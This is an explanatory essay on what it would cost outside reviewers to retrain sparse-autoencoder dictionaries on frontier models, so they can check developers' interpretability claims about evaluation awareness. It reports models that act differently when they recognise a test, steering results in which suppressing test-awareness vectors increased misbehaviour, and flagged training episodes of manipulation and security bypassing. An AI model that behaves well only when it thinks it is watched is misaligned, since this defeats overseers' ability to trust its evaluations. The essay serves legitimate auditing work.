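# What it would cost outside reviewers to retrain sparse dictionaries on frontier AI models

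## What a sparse dictionary is and why a reviewer would retrain one

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal numbers of a larger AI model. It rewrites those numbers as a short list of active features drawn from a very large set, called a dictionary. People can often name what a feature represents, such as computer code, French text or an apology. Researchers developed the method on small language models and had applied it to commercial ones by 2024.

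AI developers now sometimes cite features in the safety documents they publish for new models. They draw conclusions from whether a feature that seems to track a worrying concept becomes active. An outside reviewer who doubts such a conclusion can train another dictionary on the same model and check whether it supports the same conclusion. This requires access to the model, a lot of computing power, and people who have trained dictionaries before.

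### Activations, and why they are hard to read

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of d numbers, where d is several thousand or more in a large model. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from it and from the vectors of earlier tokens, and adds the result back in. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. Its values at one layer, for one token, are an activation, and activations are a sparse autoencoder's only input. A model with 80 layers and d = 8,192 produces 80,000 activations on a prompt of 1,000 tokens, or about 655 million numbers.

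The individual numbers in the vector are hard to interpret, because the same position may be high for unrelated kinds of text. The usual explanation starts from the idea that a model represents a concept as a direction in d-dimensional space, and that the concept is more strongly present the further an activation extends along that direction. If all the directions had to be at right angles, a model with d = 8,192 could represent only 8,192 concepts, and a model that covers many subjects and languages presumably needs more. Far more directions fit if they only have to be nearly at right angles. Two random directions in d dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√d, which is 0.011 for d = 8,192.

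Packing directions this way causes crosstalk. If m concepts are active at once, each with strength 1, they add noise of roughly √(m/d) along the direction of any other concept. With 50 active concepts the noise is 0.08, so a real signal of 1 stands out easily, but with 5,000 it rises to 0.78, which is too high to pick out the signal reliably. So a model can represent many more concepts than it has dimensions, as long as any one token involves only a few of them. This arrangement is called superposition. It is still a hypothesis about large models, and much of the evidence for it is slightly circular, because it consists of methods that assume superposition finding features that people recognise.

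### The autoencoder, with a worked example

A sparse autoencoder tries to undo the packing. Its encoder takes an activation x and computes n scores, one for each feature:

f = ReLU(E x + b)

Here n is the width of the dictionary, usually many times d. E is an n × d table of learned weights, b is a list of n learned offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from whatever features are left:

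x̂ = D f + c

Each column of D is one feature's direction in the model's own space, and c is a learned offset. Training adjusts E, D, b and c over a very large number of activations to bring down the loss:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ ‖Dᵢ‖

The squared distance ‖x − x̂‖² penalises reconstruction error. The sum penalises active features, and λ sets the strength of that penalty. The factor ‖Dᵢ‖ is the length of a feature's column. Without it, training could reduce the penalty by shrinking all the scores and lengthening the columns to compensate. Many designs omit this penalty and instead keep only the k largest scores on each token. In both designs, the average number of active features per token, written k or L0, is far smaller than n.

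A toy example has d = 3 and n = 5. To keep the arithmetic simple, each feature's encoder weights equal its decoder direction, every offset in b is −0.5, and c is zero. The activation is x = (3, 2, 0.2).

| Feature | Direction | Overlap with x | After the offset | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "this is a test" | (1, 0, 0) | 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| computer code | (0, 1, 0) | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| deleting a file | (0, 0, 1) | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0 |
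| an apology | (−0.6, 0, −0.8) | −1.96 | −2.46 | 0 |
| a calendar date | (0, −0.6, 0.8) | −1.04 | −1.54 | 0 |

Two features are active. The decoder adds 2.5 times one direction to 1.5 times the other and gets (2.5, 1.5, 0), which differs from x by (0.5, 0.5, 0.2). The squared length of that difference is 0.54, and dividing it by the squared length of x, 13.04, gives a reconstruction error of about 4%. With λ = 0.1, the penalty for active features is 0.4, so the loss is 0.54 + 0.4 = 0.94. The activation also had a small component along "deleting a file", but it was smaller than the offset, so that feature's value is zero.

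Training uses no labels for concepts such as tests or files, so a finished feature has a number but no name. A person, or more often another language model, reads the passages on which the feature is most active and writes a label. The label can be wrong: a feature labeled "this is a test" might instead track scenarios that sound stilted and made up, which are common in tests.

### A claim about test awareness

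Features of roughly this kind appear in Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, from September 2025. A system card is a developer's report on how it tested a new model. The concern was evaluation awareness, meaning that a model recognises when it is being tested. According to *Tim Hua's Shortform*, Sonnet 4.5 became more evaluation-aware over post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Over the same stage, dictionary features related to evaluations became active more often, including one labelled "AI safety". Anthropic's researchers then steered the model, adding or subtracting these features' directions while it ran, to see how its behaviour would change.

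If a model behaves well only because it has recognized a test, its good results are weak evidence of how it will behave with real users. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) claims that severe and pervasive misalignment is unlikely to have gone unnoticed, given the company's alignment assessment. It also lists limitations, including that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes. Evidence about a test feature therefore affects how far anyone should trust the assessment, which supports the report's conclusion about risk.

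Dictionary features stayed in use for some months. In February 2026, Anthropic listed them among its practical tools for investigating Claude Opus 4.6, and they appear again in its April card for Claude Mythos Preview. *White-Box Interpretability*, a set of notes on the Mythos Preview card, describes an automated pipeline that flagged training transcripts with feature activations at the 99th percentile. The pipeline found episodes of strategic manipulation and of bypassing security.

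Anthropic used other methods to study the same question in later system cards. In the June *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, it measured test awareness with contrastive vectors. To make one, researchers record activations on prompts that invoke a concept and on matched prompts that do not, and take the difference. Anthropic also used natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built from two copies of the model under study. One copy turns an activation into a sentence or so of text, and the other tries to recover the activation from the text. In the September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic relied on this method for its main analysis of the model's internals, and took all the activations from an early snapshot of the model.

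So a reviewer who retrains a dictionary on one of the newest models will probably be testing a claim that the developer reached by another method. The dictionary costs the same, but the reviewer has no published feature to match against and has to start from the concept. The reviewer also has to know which snapshot of the model the claim is about.

### Presence, effect and absence

Claims about features come in three kinds, and each needs different evidence. A presence claim is that the model represents X. An effect claim is that changing the feature for X changes what the model does. An absence claim is that nothing tracking X was active.

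Presence is the easiest claim to support. For Sonnet 4.5, it means that some feature reliably becomes active when the model is in a test. One convincing feature is enough, but finding one doesn't show whether it affects the model's behaviour. In one case from the Mythos 5 card, someone began the model's reply with text from a fictitious "breach manual". The model continued briefly, then refused to go on. Nothing it wrote mentioned a test, but the natural language autoencoder repeatedly described the situation as one. Anthropic concluded that the model had recognised a test of its compliance, but could not determine from this example whether that contributed to the refusal.

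Supporting an effect claim requires intervening on the model. In the toy example, switching off "this is a test" means subtracting 2.5 × (1, 0, 0) from the activation, which leaves (0.5, 2, 0.2), and then letting the model continue its computation. Anthropic did the same kind of test on Mythos 5 with contrastive vectors, using 200 audit scenarios it chose because the model's outputs often expressed suspicion in them. It suppressed three vectors related to testing and, as controls, five unrelated to safety, such as the difference between a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it.

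The results were mixed:

- The vector from prompts about an agent that behaves differently when observed gave the clearest result. Suppressing it made the model voice less suspicion and misbehave more.
- Suppressing the vector for having one's outputs monitored raised misbehaviour, with no significant drop in voiced suspicion.
- The vector with the most literal contrast, an AI "undergoing testing" against an AI having a conversation, had effects within the noise of the controls.

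Anthropic describes this as a modest increase in several kinds of misbehaviour, in line with its earlier models. But the control vectors also changed how much the model misbehaved, by amounts comparable to or smaller than the effect of the strongest test-related vector. Anthropic credits outside researchers with finding that the literal vector may also make the model chattier and friendlier, and has confirmed this in some of its own experiments. Suppressing something in this region of the model does seem to make it behave worse, but the experiment only weakly supports the claim that what is suppressed is a belief about being tested.

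Some claims about effects are also made without an intervention to support them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 states in its summary that evaluation awareness "has so far shown only modest behavioral effects". Its section on evaluation awareness reports how well the model can tell tests from real use, but contains no steering experiment. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, makes a similar complaint about Claude Mythos 5.2. In that model's audit, 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more out of 10 for test awareness, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. The score's definition includes awareness shaping "a substantive choice", so it nominally covers effect as well as presence. However, the scores come from a judge model rating what interpretability tools found in each transcript, and cheema finds little or no estimate in the card of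 how much the awareness changes behaviour, or in which direction.

An absence claim would be the most reassuring kind, for example that the model behaved well while no feature for "this is a test" was active. It is also the hardest to establish, because the model may represent a concept even when no feature for it is active. The dictionary may have no feature for the concept, or the feature may miss weak cases, as "deleting a file" did in the toy example. The concept may also be in the part of the activation that the dictionary fails to rebuild, or at a layer where nobody trained a dictionary.

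The Mythos 5 card illustrates the danger, although its example involves no dictionary. Anthropic built some audit scenarios from real coding sessions to make them more lifelike. On these, the contrastive vectors gave test-awareness scores comparable to those from genuine internal use. A developer with only that instrument could have reported that the model did not notice the test. But on the same kind of scenario, the natural language autoencoder showed markedly more test awareness than in genuine use, as did asking the model afterwards how realistic the situation had been. Across the whole audit, the three measures were positively but only slightly correlated. Anthropic suggests that they may pick up different kinds of awareness, or that some of them may be noisy or biased, but does not say which explanation is right.

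### Why not use the developer's dictionary?

The developer chose the layer, the width and the training text, wrote or commissioned the labels, and then decided which features to report. A reviewer who borrows the dictionary inherits all of those choices, and if it has no feature for some concept, careful reading will not reveal one. Two dictionaries trained on identical data from different random starting points do not fully agree, so any single one is a sample of what training could have produced. These problems can arise even when the developer acts in good faith. Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, points out that the Mythos Preview card does not report its two main sets of interpretability tools together on the episodes that matter most for alignment, so outsiders cannot compare them there. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* adds that most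 of the evaluators in that card come from the same model family as the model they evaluate, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. A serious objection to retraining is that the developer's dictionary is probably bigger and better trained than any a reviewer could pay for. If the reviewer's cheaper dictionary lacks the test feature, the most likely explanation may be the smaller budget. This weakens absence claims most, since a poor dictionary lacks features for many concepts. Presence claims hold up better, because finding the same feature in a smaller, independent dictionary is decent evidence that the developer's was not an accident. The reviewer would still need the developer's permission to access the activations, since Anthropic and most of its closest rivals keep the weights of their best models private.

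## Choosing the number of features and training tokens

A reviewer with access to a model's activations still has to choose the dictionary's width n, which is its number of features, and the number of tokens T whose activations it is trained on. These choices determine most of the cost. For a given model, the amount of computation is proportional to n × T, so doubling both n and T quadruples it.

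Published scaling laws help reviewers choose the number of features and training tokens. A scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to a series of small training runs and use to predict a larger one. The two most useful studies, both from 2024, cover GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet. Newer scaling laws come from open models with 9 billion parameters or fewer. Anyone planning a dictionary for a current frontier model must therefore extrapolate from older or smaller models.

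### Width and reconstruction error

At OpenAI, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained dictionaries on the residual stream of GPT-4, at a layer five-sixths of the way through the model. Their largest had 16 million features and used 40 billion tokens. They kept only the k largest scores on each token, which let them set the sparsity exactly. They also trained a series of smaller dictionaries to convergence, meaning until the error had practically stopped falling, and fitted this law to the results:

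L(n, k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

L is the reconstruction error, scaled so that always guessing the average activation gives an error of 1. The first term shrinks as n grows. The second term doesn't contain n at all, so extra width never removes it. With k = 32 the law reduces to roughly

L = 1.49 × n^(−0.163) + 0.199

and it gives these values:

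| Features (n) | Error at k = 32 | Error at k = 128 |
|---|---|---|
| 131,072 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| 1 million | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| 16 million | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| 1 billion | 0.25 | 0.20 |

The bottom two rows are extrapolations, because the 16-million-feature run was not part of the series used for the fit. Going from 1 million to 16 million features at k = 32 cuts the first term by 36%, but the total error by only 16%.

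Up to a point, raising k is a cheaper way to lower the error, but the law only holds while k is small compared with d. In tests on GPT-2 small, an early language model with d = 768, dictionaries with k = 512 learned many features that were active on a large share of tokens, and these features were noticeably harder to interpret. A reviewer who wants features that people can label should probably keep k between 32 and a few hundred.

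Low error is also only a proxy for what the reviewer wants, a feature for the disputed concept. Gao and colleagues tested for specific features more directly with 61 yes-or-no datasets, on questions such as sentiment or the language of a text. For each dataset, they looked for the single feature that best predicted the answer. On GPT-2 small, wider dictionaries generally did better. A reviewer could build a similar dataset for the concept in dispute and use it to compare widths.

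Even with the 16-million-feature dictionary, replacing GPT-4's activations with the dictionary's reconstructions made the model's predictions as poor as those of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The same dictionary scores 98.2% on a more common measure, which compares using the reconstructions with setting the activations to zero. Zeroing the residual stream does so much damage that almost any dictionary scores well by comparison, so a high score of this kind in a developer's report should give a reviewer little reassurance.

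The table is probably optimistic for today's frontier models. Within the GPT-4 family, larger models needed more features to reach the same error at k = 32, and their error fell more slowly as n grew. A recent result on a small model also suggests that dictionaries fit larger models less well. In *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026) trained dictionaries on Llama-3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. With 128k features and k = 32, their best dictionary left 28% of the variance unexplained, compared with the 42% that OpenAI's law gives for GPT-4. The two studies used different layers and text, so model size may explain only part of the gap.

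The rate at which extra width reduces error also depends on the layer. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, refitted OpenAI's law layer by layer, using 844 published dictionaries for all 68 layers of two Gemma 2 models from Google. The geometry of the activations, including the number of independent directions in which they vary locally, predicted the differences between layers, while depth alone did not do so reliably. Most layers had only two widths in common, so the individual slopes are rough and leave out the error that extra width can't remove. Still, the exponent from one late layer of GPT-4 is a poor guide to a different layer of another model. Training three or four small dictionaries at the target layer would give the reviewer a slope for that layer before the expensive run starts.

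### How the token budget grows with width

Wider dictionaries also need more training tokens. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens to convergence grew as about n^0.65 for GPT-4 and n^0.6 for GPT-2 small, where n is the number of features. At the GPT-4 exponent, a dictionary with 16 times the features needs 16^0.65 ≈ 6.1 times the tokens. Each token also takes about 16 times as much arithmetic, so total arithmetic rises by a factor of 16 × 6.1 ≈ 97. The exponent is uncertain because the number of tokens depends on the learning rate (the size of each training adjustment), and Gao and colleagues tried only a coarse range of rates. The largest learning rate that still worked fell as 1/√n, so it was a quarter as large for a dictionary 16 times as wide.

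Training of the 16-million-feature dictionary ran out of compute before it converged. Full training would have taken more than the 40 billion tokens used, so a reviewer who trains on the same number of tokens will also get a partly trained dictionary.

It may be acceptable to stop before convergence and choose the number of features (n) and training tokens (T) that give the lowest error for a fixed amount of compute. Gao and colleagues found that this error also follows a power law in compute, plus a floor, although their smallest models were off the trend. They call this way of choosing n and T arguably unprincipled, because the goal of training is good features, and a wider dictionary reaches a low error more easily just by having more features to choose from on each token. Ideally, they would stop somewhere between this compute-optimal point and convergence.

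Anthropic did use the compute-based rule in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), which trained dictionaries with about 1, 4 and 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. Anthropic first varied the number of features and training steps in smaller runs to find the best split of compute between them. As compute grew, the best values of both grew as power laws, with the number of features growing somewhat faster. With ten times the compute, an equal split would multiply each by 3.2, so the number of features should grow by a bit more than that and the number of tokens by a bit less. OpenAI's convergence exponent implies a similar split, with 4.0 times the features and 2.5 times the tokens. Anthropic withheld the model's size and the units on some plots, so outsiders can copy how it divided its compute more easily than how much it used.

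The exponent of 0.65 can't hold forever, because if tokens grow more slowly than features, the average number of examples per feature keeps falling. With 16 times as many features, it falls by a factor of 2.6. Templeton and colleagues reason that if a feature needs some fixed number of examples, the number of tokens has to grow in proportion to the number of features. Under that rule, training 16 times as many features takes 256 times the compute.

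Part of the disagreement goes away once "tokens" has two meanings. Koriagin and colleagues separated the number of different activations in the training set from the total number of training presentations, in which the same activation can come up many times. They trained 96 dictionaries at one layer of Llama-3.1 8B, with widths from 16k to 128k and totals of up to 1.28 billion presentations. For each width and total, they varied how much of the data was new and how much was repeated. At the largest total, more unique data stopped helping at these points:

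| Features | Unique activations needed |
|---|---|
| 16k | 20–40 million |
| 32k | 40–80 million |
| 64k | 80–160 million |
| 128k | 160–320 million |

The number of unique activations needed doubles with each doubling of width, and comes to roughly 1,200 to 2,400 per feature. More unique data is considered to have stopped helping once explained variance is within 0.005 of the best value, which is an arbitrary threshold. The amount needed also depends on the type of text. With 32k features and half the total budget, Python code needed 40 million unique activations and mathematical text needed 80 million. At two widths, more unique data came with slightly more feature absorption, which explained variance doesn't capture. Absorption happens when a narrow feature takes over some of the cases that a broader feature should cover.

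They summarise the trade-off in a newer law:

explained variance = 0.760 − A n^(−α) − B N^(−β)

N is an effective number of activations, which counts repeats as less than new activations. If U activations each appear R extra times, then N = U[1 + R*(1 − e^(−R/R*))]. A repeat is worth almost as much as a new activation when R is well below R*, and almost nothing when R is far above it. The fitted R* falls as about n^(−0.526), so repeats lose their value sooner in wide dictionaries. This makes it harder for a reviewer to train a very wide dictionary on a small set of activations.

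Extending the linear rule from 128k to 16 million features, a factor of 128, gives 20 to 41 billion unique activations. OpenAI's 40 billion tokens are near the top of that range. The match could be luck, because the extrapolation is large and the models are very different, but it suggests that 40 billion is a reasonable order of magnitude for a dictionary of that size.

### Dead features

Some features stop activating during training and never recover, so part of the dictionary's width is wasted. Both labs counted a feature as dead if it didn't activate over ten million tokens. In the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries, 2% of features were dead at a width of 1 million features, 35% at 4 million and 65% at 34 million. That leaves about 1.0, 2.7 and 11.7 million live features. The largest dictionary was 8 times as wide as the middle one but had only 4.3 times as many live features.

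About 7% of the features in OpenAI's 16-million-feature dictionary were dead. That left about 15.6 million live features, more than Anthropic got from a dictionary twice the size. Gao and colleagues credit two changes: starting the encoder with the same directions as the decoder, and adding a second loss that trains dead features to reconstruct what the live ones miss. The second loss adds about 10% to the compute. In their tests without these changes, as many as 90% of features died, so reviewers should adopt both.

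The ten-million-token test can wrongly mark features for rare concepts as dead. A feature that correctly activates once in a billion tokens has about a 99% chance of not activating in a given ten million. Once it is marked dead, the second loss would push it towards reconstructing leftover error, perhaps overwriting what it had learned. A reviewer looking for concepts that rare needs a much longer test window.

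### How rare a concept the dictionary can hold

A reviewer can't tell from reconstruction error whether a dictionary is wide enough for a particular concept. The best evidence on this comes from Anthropic's study, in which Templeton and colleagues gave Sonnet prompts that ended in the name of a concept, such as a physicist, and took the five most active features on the final token. Sonnet wrote an explanation of each feature, and a person judged whether any explanation specifically picked out the concept. Sonnet could list every London borough when asked, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them in the 34-million-feature dictionary.

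They then compared the presence of features with word frequency, for 100 to 200 single-word concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and foods. Common elements almost always had a feature, and rarely mentioned ones often had none. In all three dictionaries, the chance of finding a feature passed 50% at a frequency slightly below 1 divided by the number of live features. As a planning rule:

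live features needed ≈ 1 / p

Here p is how often the concept occurs per token of training text. The 34-million-feature dictionary, with about 12 million live features, had even odds of including a concept that occurs once in 12 million tokens. By the same rule, a dictionary would need about a billion live features to have even odds of including a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens.

Suppose a safety claim concerns apologies, and the training text contains one every 10,000 tokens. A dictionary with about 10,000 live features would have even odds of including a feature for apologies, so 131,072 features would be more than enough. Training on 40 billion tokens would include 4 million examples.

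Now suppose the concept is test awareness, and that it appears once per billion tokens of ordinary web text. Both this frequency and the earlier one are assumptions chosen for the arithmetic. Anthropic's widest dictionary had 85 times too few live features for a concept this rare. Forty billion tokens would contain about 40 examples, but the Llama experiments suggest that a feature needs over a thousand. Repeating a smaller set of activations doesn't help if the concept isn't in it. For independent samples, Koriagin and colleagues give the chance of missing the concept as (1 − p)^U, where p is its frequency and U is the number of unique activations. With 320 million unique activations, the chance is 73%.

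So for a rare concept, the lack of a feature in a retrained dictionary tells the reviewer very little, even when the dictionary is as large as any described here. There are a few complications, and some of them help the reviewer:

- The rule comes from single words that a program can count. Test awareness has no such word, so the reviewer has to estimate p first, for instance by having a language model label a sample of the text.
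- A concept can be present without a feature of its own. A feature for large cities that aren't capitals and another for New York State together identify New York City. Something similar could happen with features for exams, AI systems and made-up scenarios.
- Concepts split as dictionaries grow. One "San Francisco" feature at 1 million became two at 4 million and eleven at 34 million. A reviewer with a wide dictionary should look for a group of related features, and switch them off together when testing an effect claim.
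- The reviewer chooses the text. If 1% of it came from test transcripts, and the concept were present on one in every 100 of their tokens, p would rise to 1 in 10,000.

Applying the last point could save a great deal of money, but Anthropic's data isn't enough to confirm that it works. Anthropic trained its dictionaries on text very similar to Sonnet's pretraining data, so whether a feature appears might depend on how common the concept is in the dictionary's text or on how well the model learned the concept.

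Neither lab's training text is well suited to supporting claims about test awareness. OpenAI trained on passages of only 64 tokens, which Gao and colleagues concede may be too short to capture GPT-4's most interesting behaviour. A model may need thousands of tokens to detect signs that a scenario is staged. Anthropic's training text contained no conversations in the format Claude uses, although the resulting features still activated on them.

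A reviewer also should not plan to find every feature. Templeton and colleagues thought it quite likely that they had found orders of magnitude fewer features than Sonnet has. They expected that finding all the features in every layer with their methods would take much more compute than training the model.

### Features spent on one curved concept

All this assumes that each concept takes up one feature or a few, which may not hold for some concepts. The time of year, for instance, might lie along a loop in the model's space rather than in a single direction. Researchers call such a shape a feature manifold. A dictionary can cover the loop with a handful of features, or with hundreds that are each active on a small stretch. If using more features for the loop keeps lowering the error, training may add them there instead of using them for rare concepts.

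Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, worked out when this becomes serious. They assume that the i-th most common concept occurs with frequency proportional to i^(−(1+α)), and that using m features for a concept leaves an error proportional to m^(−β). If β is larger than α, the number of concepts in the dictionary grows in proportion to n, the number of features. If β is smaller than α, it grows only as n^((1+β)/(1+α)). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, 16 times the features would cover about 7 times the concepts. In one simulation where only the most common concept was curved, that concept took up nearly all the features, and a dictionary with 100 million features covered only 3 million concepts.

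Real dictionaries probably do better than this. The small value of β comes from training on hollow spheres, where every point lies at the same distance from the centre. When Michaud and colleagues let the distance vary, as it would if a concept could be weakly or strongly present, the dictionaries used about two features per dimension and gained nothing from more. They regard this as probably the strongest argument against the bad case. They also searched dictionaries for a Gemma 2 model and found few large clusters of features pointing in almost the same direction, which heavy covering should produce.

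Their estimate of α is questionable. They plotted how often features activate in two published dictionaries, from most to least frequent, measured slopes of −0.57 and −0.74, and read these as an α of about 0.5 to 0.7. But in their formula the slope is −(1+α), which would make α negative and rule out the bad case. The frequencies of learned features may not match those of the underlying concepts, though, so this doesn't settle whether the bad case occurs. They leave that question open.

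Curvature can also leave a dictionary with more error without wasting any features. Zaher and colleagues trained dictionaries on 150 artificial shapes, varying dimension and curvature separately. Dimension determined how fast the error fell as the dictionaries got wider, and curvature determined how much error remained at the largest width. If the error in a reviewer's pilot runs levels off early, curvature may be the cause, in which case a wider dictionary won't fix it.

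It seems reasonable to ignore manifolds when choosing n and check for them after training. Comparing every feature's direction with those of its nearest neighbours takes far less compute than training. If thousands of features form one tight cluster, the reviewer should count them as one concept and lower the estimate of what the dictionary covers.

### The sizes people have chosen since

Later public releases have mostly used narrower dictionaries and covered many more layers. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), Google's release for its Gemma 3 models, reaches 1 million features at four layers of each model. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) and *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) each present a collection for Alibaba's Qwen models.

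| Source | Models | Features per dictionary | Active per token | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-4 | up to 16 million | set by k | one |
| Templeton and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet | 1, 4 and 34 million | under 300 | one |
| McDougall and colleagues | Gemma 3, 270 million to 27 billion parameters | 16k and 256k; up to 1 million at four layers | 10 to 150 | all |
| *Qwen-Scope* | seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, up to 35 billion parameters | 32k to 128k | 50 or 100 | all |
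| He and colleagues | Qwen3, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters | 16k and 65k | 80 or 160 | all in the two smaller models, nine in the largest |

The last study, by He and colleagues, trained many small dictionaries, and the "millions" in its title is the total number of features across them. The training data was about 9 billion tokens of educational web text. On one kind of activation, the outputs of the attention layers, the 65k-feature dictionaries preserved the model's predictions less consistently than the 16k-feature ones. He and colleagues suggest that the wider dictionaries had split stable features into less consistent pieces.

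These sizes suit a general research tool, which has to cover every layer affordably, but they are less suitable for checking a single safety claim. If Anthropic's frequency rule carries over, a 128k dictionary has at least a 50% chance of including a concept only if the concept occurs at least once in about 130,000 tokens. A reviewer checking one claim can usually skip most layers and spend the savings on a wider dictionary.

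### Putting n and T together

The next table combines the rules, with 7% of features assumed dead. Unique tokens follow the linear trend from Llama-3.1 8B. Total tokens start from OpenAI's 40 billion at 16 million features and scale as n^0.65. The compute column is that total multiplied by n.

| Features (n) | Rarest concept with even odds | Unique tokens | Total tokens | Compute (1 million features = 1) |
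|---|---|---|---|---|
| 131,072 | 1 in 120,000 | 0.16–0.32 billion | 1.7 billion | 0.03 |
| 1 million | 1 in 1 million | 1.3–2.6 billion | 6.6 billion | 1 |
| 16 million | 1 in 16 million | 20–41 billion | 40 billion | 97 |
| 1 billion | 1 in 1 billion | 1.3–2.6 trillion | 0.6 trillion | 93,000 |

The bottom row is impossible, because a run can't use more unique tokens than total tokens. At least one of the trends must stop holding before that point, and OpenAI's researchers expected theirs to. If the linear trend holds, a billion features would cost two to four times more than the table shows. The total for 16 million features may also be too low, since that run had not converged.

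For most claims, it is sensible to start with a few pilot runs of up to 131,072 features at the disputed layer, which together cost a small fraction of a 1-million-feature run. They would show the local slope, the share of dead features, and whether the concept appears in the chosen text. For a presence or effect claim, a reasonable main run is then 1 million features trained on about 7 billion tokens, provided the concept appears at least once per million tokens. A run with 16 million features and 40 billion tokens costs about a hundred times more, which is hard to justify unless the claim is about absence or the developer could fairly dismiss a smaller dictionary as too weak. If the concept is rarer than 1 in 16 million tokens, changing the text is the only affordable option.

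## Running the frontier model to collect activations

Before training a dictionary, someone has to run the target model over billions of tokens and save the activations from the disputed layer. The size of the frontier model matters most at this stage, because every token has to pass through the model. Training the dictionary afterwards only involves the saved activations, which are vectors of length d.

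Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, published in February 2026, describes such a run in detail. The interpretability company collected one layer's activations for 3 billion tokens overnight from Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model with about a trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot. It then trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations and used the autoencoder's features to steer the model. The post doesn't give the dictionary's width or reconstruction error, so it is better evidence about the cost of collection than about whether 3 billion tokens were enough. By the convergence trend from GPT-4, they would be enough for about 300,000 features.

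### How Goodfire collected the activations

Goodfire collected the layer's values using an inference server, the kind of program that companies use to serve a model to many users at once. The server keeps the GPUs busy by constantly merging incoming texts into large batches. The more obvious method is to load the model in ordinary research code and copy out the values as each text goes through, but at 100 tokens per second, Goodfire's example of naive throughput, 3 billion tokens would take 347 days. Goodfire chose SGLang over vLLM, the other leading open-source server, because it expected to need fewer changes to the code.

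An inference server handles text in two phases. During prefill, the model reads many tokens of a prompt at once, limited by the speed of the GPU's arithmetic. During decode, it writes a reply one token at a time, which is much slower per token. Collecting activations needs only prefill. A token's activation depends only on that token and the ones before it, so a model reading a finished transcript computes practically the same activations as it did while writing it. Any replies can therefore come from an earlier run, and the server can read the complete texts as prompts. Skipping decode also let Goodfire leave out CUDA graphs, which are pre-recorded sequences of GPU operations that mainly speed up decode and make it harder to insert extra steps for copying activations.

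Kimi K2 is too large for one GPU, so Goodfire split it across eight. Partway through a layer, each GPU has only part of the result, and the eight then combine their parts. Goodfire copied the residual stream just after this step, once the layer's last block had added its output. The residual stream vector is complete at that point, so Goodfire needed no extra code to assemble it.

The remaining problem was getting the data to disk without making the model wait. Goodfire did this in stages:

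1. The GPU copies the activations into a reserved area of its own memory, which is fast, and the model carries on.
2. The server adds a short record to a queue, noting where the copy is and which text it came from.
3. A separate thread on the ordinary processor waits until the copy is complete, then moves it to main memory.
4. Another thread sorts the activations by text, compresses them and writes them to disk.

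The sorting is necessary because the server packs unrelated texts into one batch and spreads long texts over several. The last thread has to separate the texts and work out each token's original position. A reviewer should test this step carefully, because if it attached activations to the wrong words, the dictionary would still train normally, but the passages used to label its features would be wrong.

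### Formulas for computing and storage

With all this in place, a node of eight GPUs processed 14,000 tokens per second. The general formula is:

GPU-hours = T × g / (3,600 × r)

Collecting activations takes T × g / (3,600 × r) GPU-hours, where T is the number of tokens, g is the number of GPUs in a node, and r is the number of tokens the node processes per second. For Goodfire's run, the formula gives 3 billion × 8 / (3,600 × 14,000) ≈ 480 GPU-hours, or six hours on ten nodes. Goodfire estimates that a more naive approach on the same hardware would have taken close to a week, so its engineering cut the GPU time by a factor of more than 20.

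Goodfire doesn't name the type of GPU, so the 480 hours are hard to convert into money or into hours on another chip. The speed also depends on the model. Kimi K2 is a mixture-of-experts model, meaning each token passes through only some of its parameters, and an equally large model that used all of them would be much slower. Very long texts also slow a model down, and Goodfire doesn't give the length of the texts in this run. A reviewer should measure r in a short trial on the actual model and text before committing to a budget.

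The formula for storage is:

bytes = T × d × b × m

Here b is the number of bytes used to store each value, usually 2 or 4, and m is the number of layers. Goodfire's activations took up about 33 TB after compression, or 11,000 bytes per token. The post gives neither d nor b, so the amount of space saved by compression is unknown.

The next table applies both formulas to the token totals from the previous section, assuming Goodfire's speed, one layer, d = 8,192, 2 bytes per number and no compression.

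| Features | Total tokens | GPU-hours | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 131,072 | 1.7 billion | 270 | 28 TB |
| 1 million | 6.6 billion | 1,050 | 108 TB |
| 16 million | 40 billion | 6,350 | 655 TB |

A reviewer who stores the activations may need to collect fewer of them, because training can reuse them. If the trend from Llama-3.1 8B holds, a dictionary with 1 million features needs only 1.3 to 2.6 billion unique activations. Collecting and storing those would take 210 to 410 GPU-hours and 21 to 43 TB. At 16 million features, the number of unique activations needed is about equal to the total used in training, so reuse would save little or nothing.

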